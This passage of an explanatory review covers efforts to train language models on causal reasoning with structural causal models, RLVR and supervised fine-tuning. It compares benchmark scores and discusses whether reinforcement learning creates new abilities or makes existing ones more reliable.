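|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The trained model came close to GPT-5.5 on the kind of SCM it was trained on. About half of the gain carried over to SCMs that use the names of medical concepts, where the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 still did better. Even GPT-5.5 scores low, partly because the model has to give the value of every variable and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, as in the p^k argument.

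Training on code also helped when the researchers described the medical SCMs in ordinary sentences. It helped more than training on sentences about nonsense variables, and training on code and then on those sentences worked best.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved about as much from SCMs it had written itself as from ones written by GPT-5. A model can learn from its own SCMs because running the program gives the right answer even when the model couldn't have worked it out.

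### Supervised training on a wider range of questions

Dai and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Their method, UniCo, generates 18 types of question across the three rungs and presents them as formulas, Python code or short stories. Three larger models wrote solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 66,603 examples. Average accuracy on new questions of the same types rose from 24.2% to 51.2% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 25.1% to 53.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Both scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which wrote some of the solutions and scored 34.9%.

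They also measured how often a question can be answered with a calculation from a lower rung. For an average treatment effect, they delete the arrows leaving the treatment and check whether the treatment is d-separated from the outcome. If it is, subtracting the two observed rates gives the right answer. In the hospital example it isn't, because severity still connects treatment and outcome. When they generated SCMs and questions at random, 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions could be answered with a lower-rung calculation. They reduced the share to 37.9% in UniCo's final dataset. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on these questions and 17.1% on the rest, so a test that doesn't score the two kinds separately can make a model look better at intervention than it is.

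UniCo raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven outside benchmarks from 58.4% to 68.1%, while supervised training on CauGym's data raised it only to 60.2%. The same supervised training raised the model's score on CaLM, the benchmark CauGym copies, from 59.3% to 65.5%. This modest gain fits the idea that much of the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement came from its very low starting score, but RLVR might have produced a larger gain from the same data.

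UniCo's gains included a rise from 32.3% to 47.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model on Corr2Cause, which UniCo doesn't train on directly. Before UniCo training, the model scored 67.6% on CounterBench, although Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored at chance on it. Dai and colleagues class CounterBench's questions as ambiguous, which strengthens the suspicion that the benchmark's wording or scoring explains GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

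### Whether RLVR creates an ability

RLVR could give a model an ability it lacked, or make it use one it already had more reliably. One way to tell is to let the model try each question many times. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). If training raises its single-attempt accuracy to 80%, the model becomes far more reliable at finding an answer it could already find before training.

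Pass@k can't settle the matter on yes/no questions, because a few guesses will nearly always include the right answer. Numerical answers have a milder version of this problem. A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, and 128 uniformly random guesses would include the correct one 72% of the time. Researchers therefore need to check the reasoning as well.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. None of the tasks was causal. On problems of the length seen in pretraining, RLVR improved single attempts but not pass@128. When they applied RLVR to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose too, even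 on problems with up to 20 operations. RLVR on problems that were far too hard for the models did not have this effect.

RLVR also required some earlier exposure to the context of the problems. When the researchers set the problems in a different context, RLVR failed if that context had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data but worked at 1%, even though the pretraining examples in that context were very simple.

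*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RLVR sometimes adds very little. The researchers supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For OLMo-3-7B, these were a full stop followed by a blank line, and then the word "Okay". Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. That training had made the model more likely to open its answers the same way. The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data, and "Chicken" became an opening that triggered reasoning. They tested maths and coding but, again, no causal tasks.

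A better opening can't explain most of the RLCausal results, because those models had already had instruction tuning and were prompted to reason both before and after RLVR. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on intervention questions rose from 51% to 90%. Even so, RLVR seems to have strengthened methods the models already had more than it created new ones. The 7-billion-parameter model already used the step-by-step method in 11% of its solutions to hard association questions before that method became its usual one, and fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions produced a good part of the gain on intervention questions. No model used the twin network before RLVR, and none used it afterward.

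Making each step more reliable can still allow a model to complete solutions that it could hardly ever complete before, as in the arithmetic experiments. Training on the growing SCMs in CauSim may work this way, since each new size is only a little harder than the last. For probabilistic counterfactuals, the models may first need to see the method used. Lu and colleagues gave them instructions for building a twin network but did not train them on worked solutions before RLVR.
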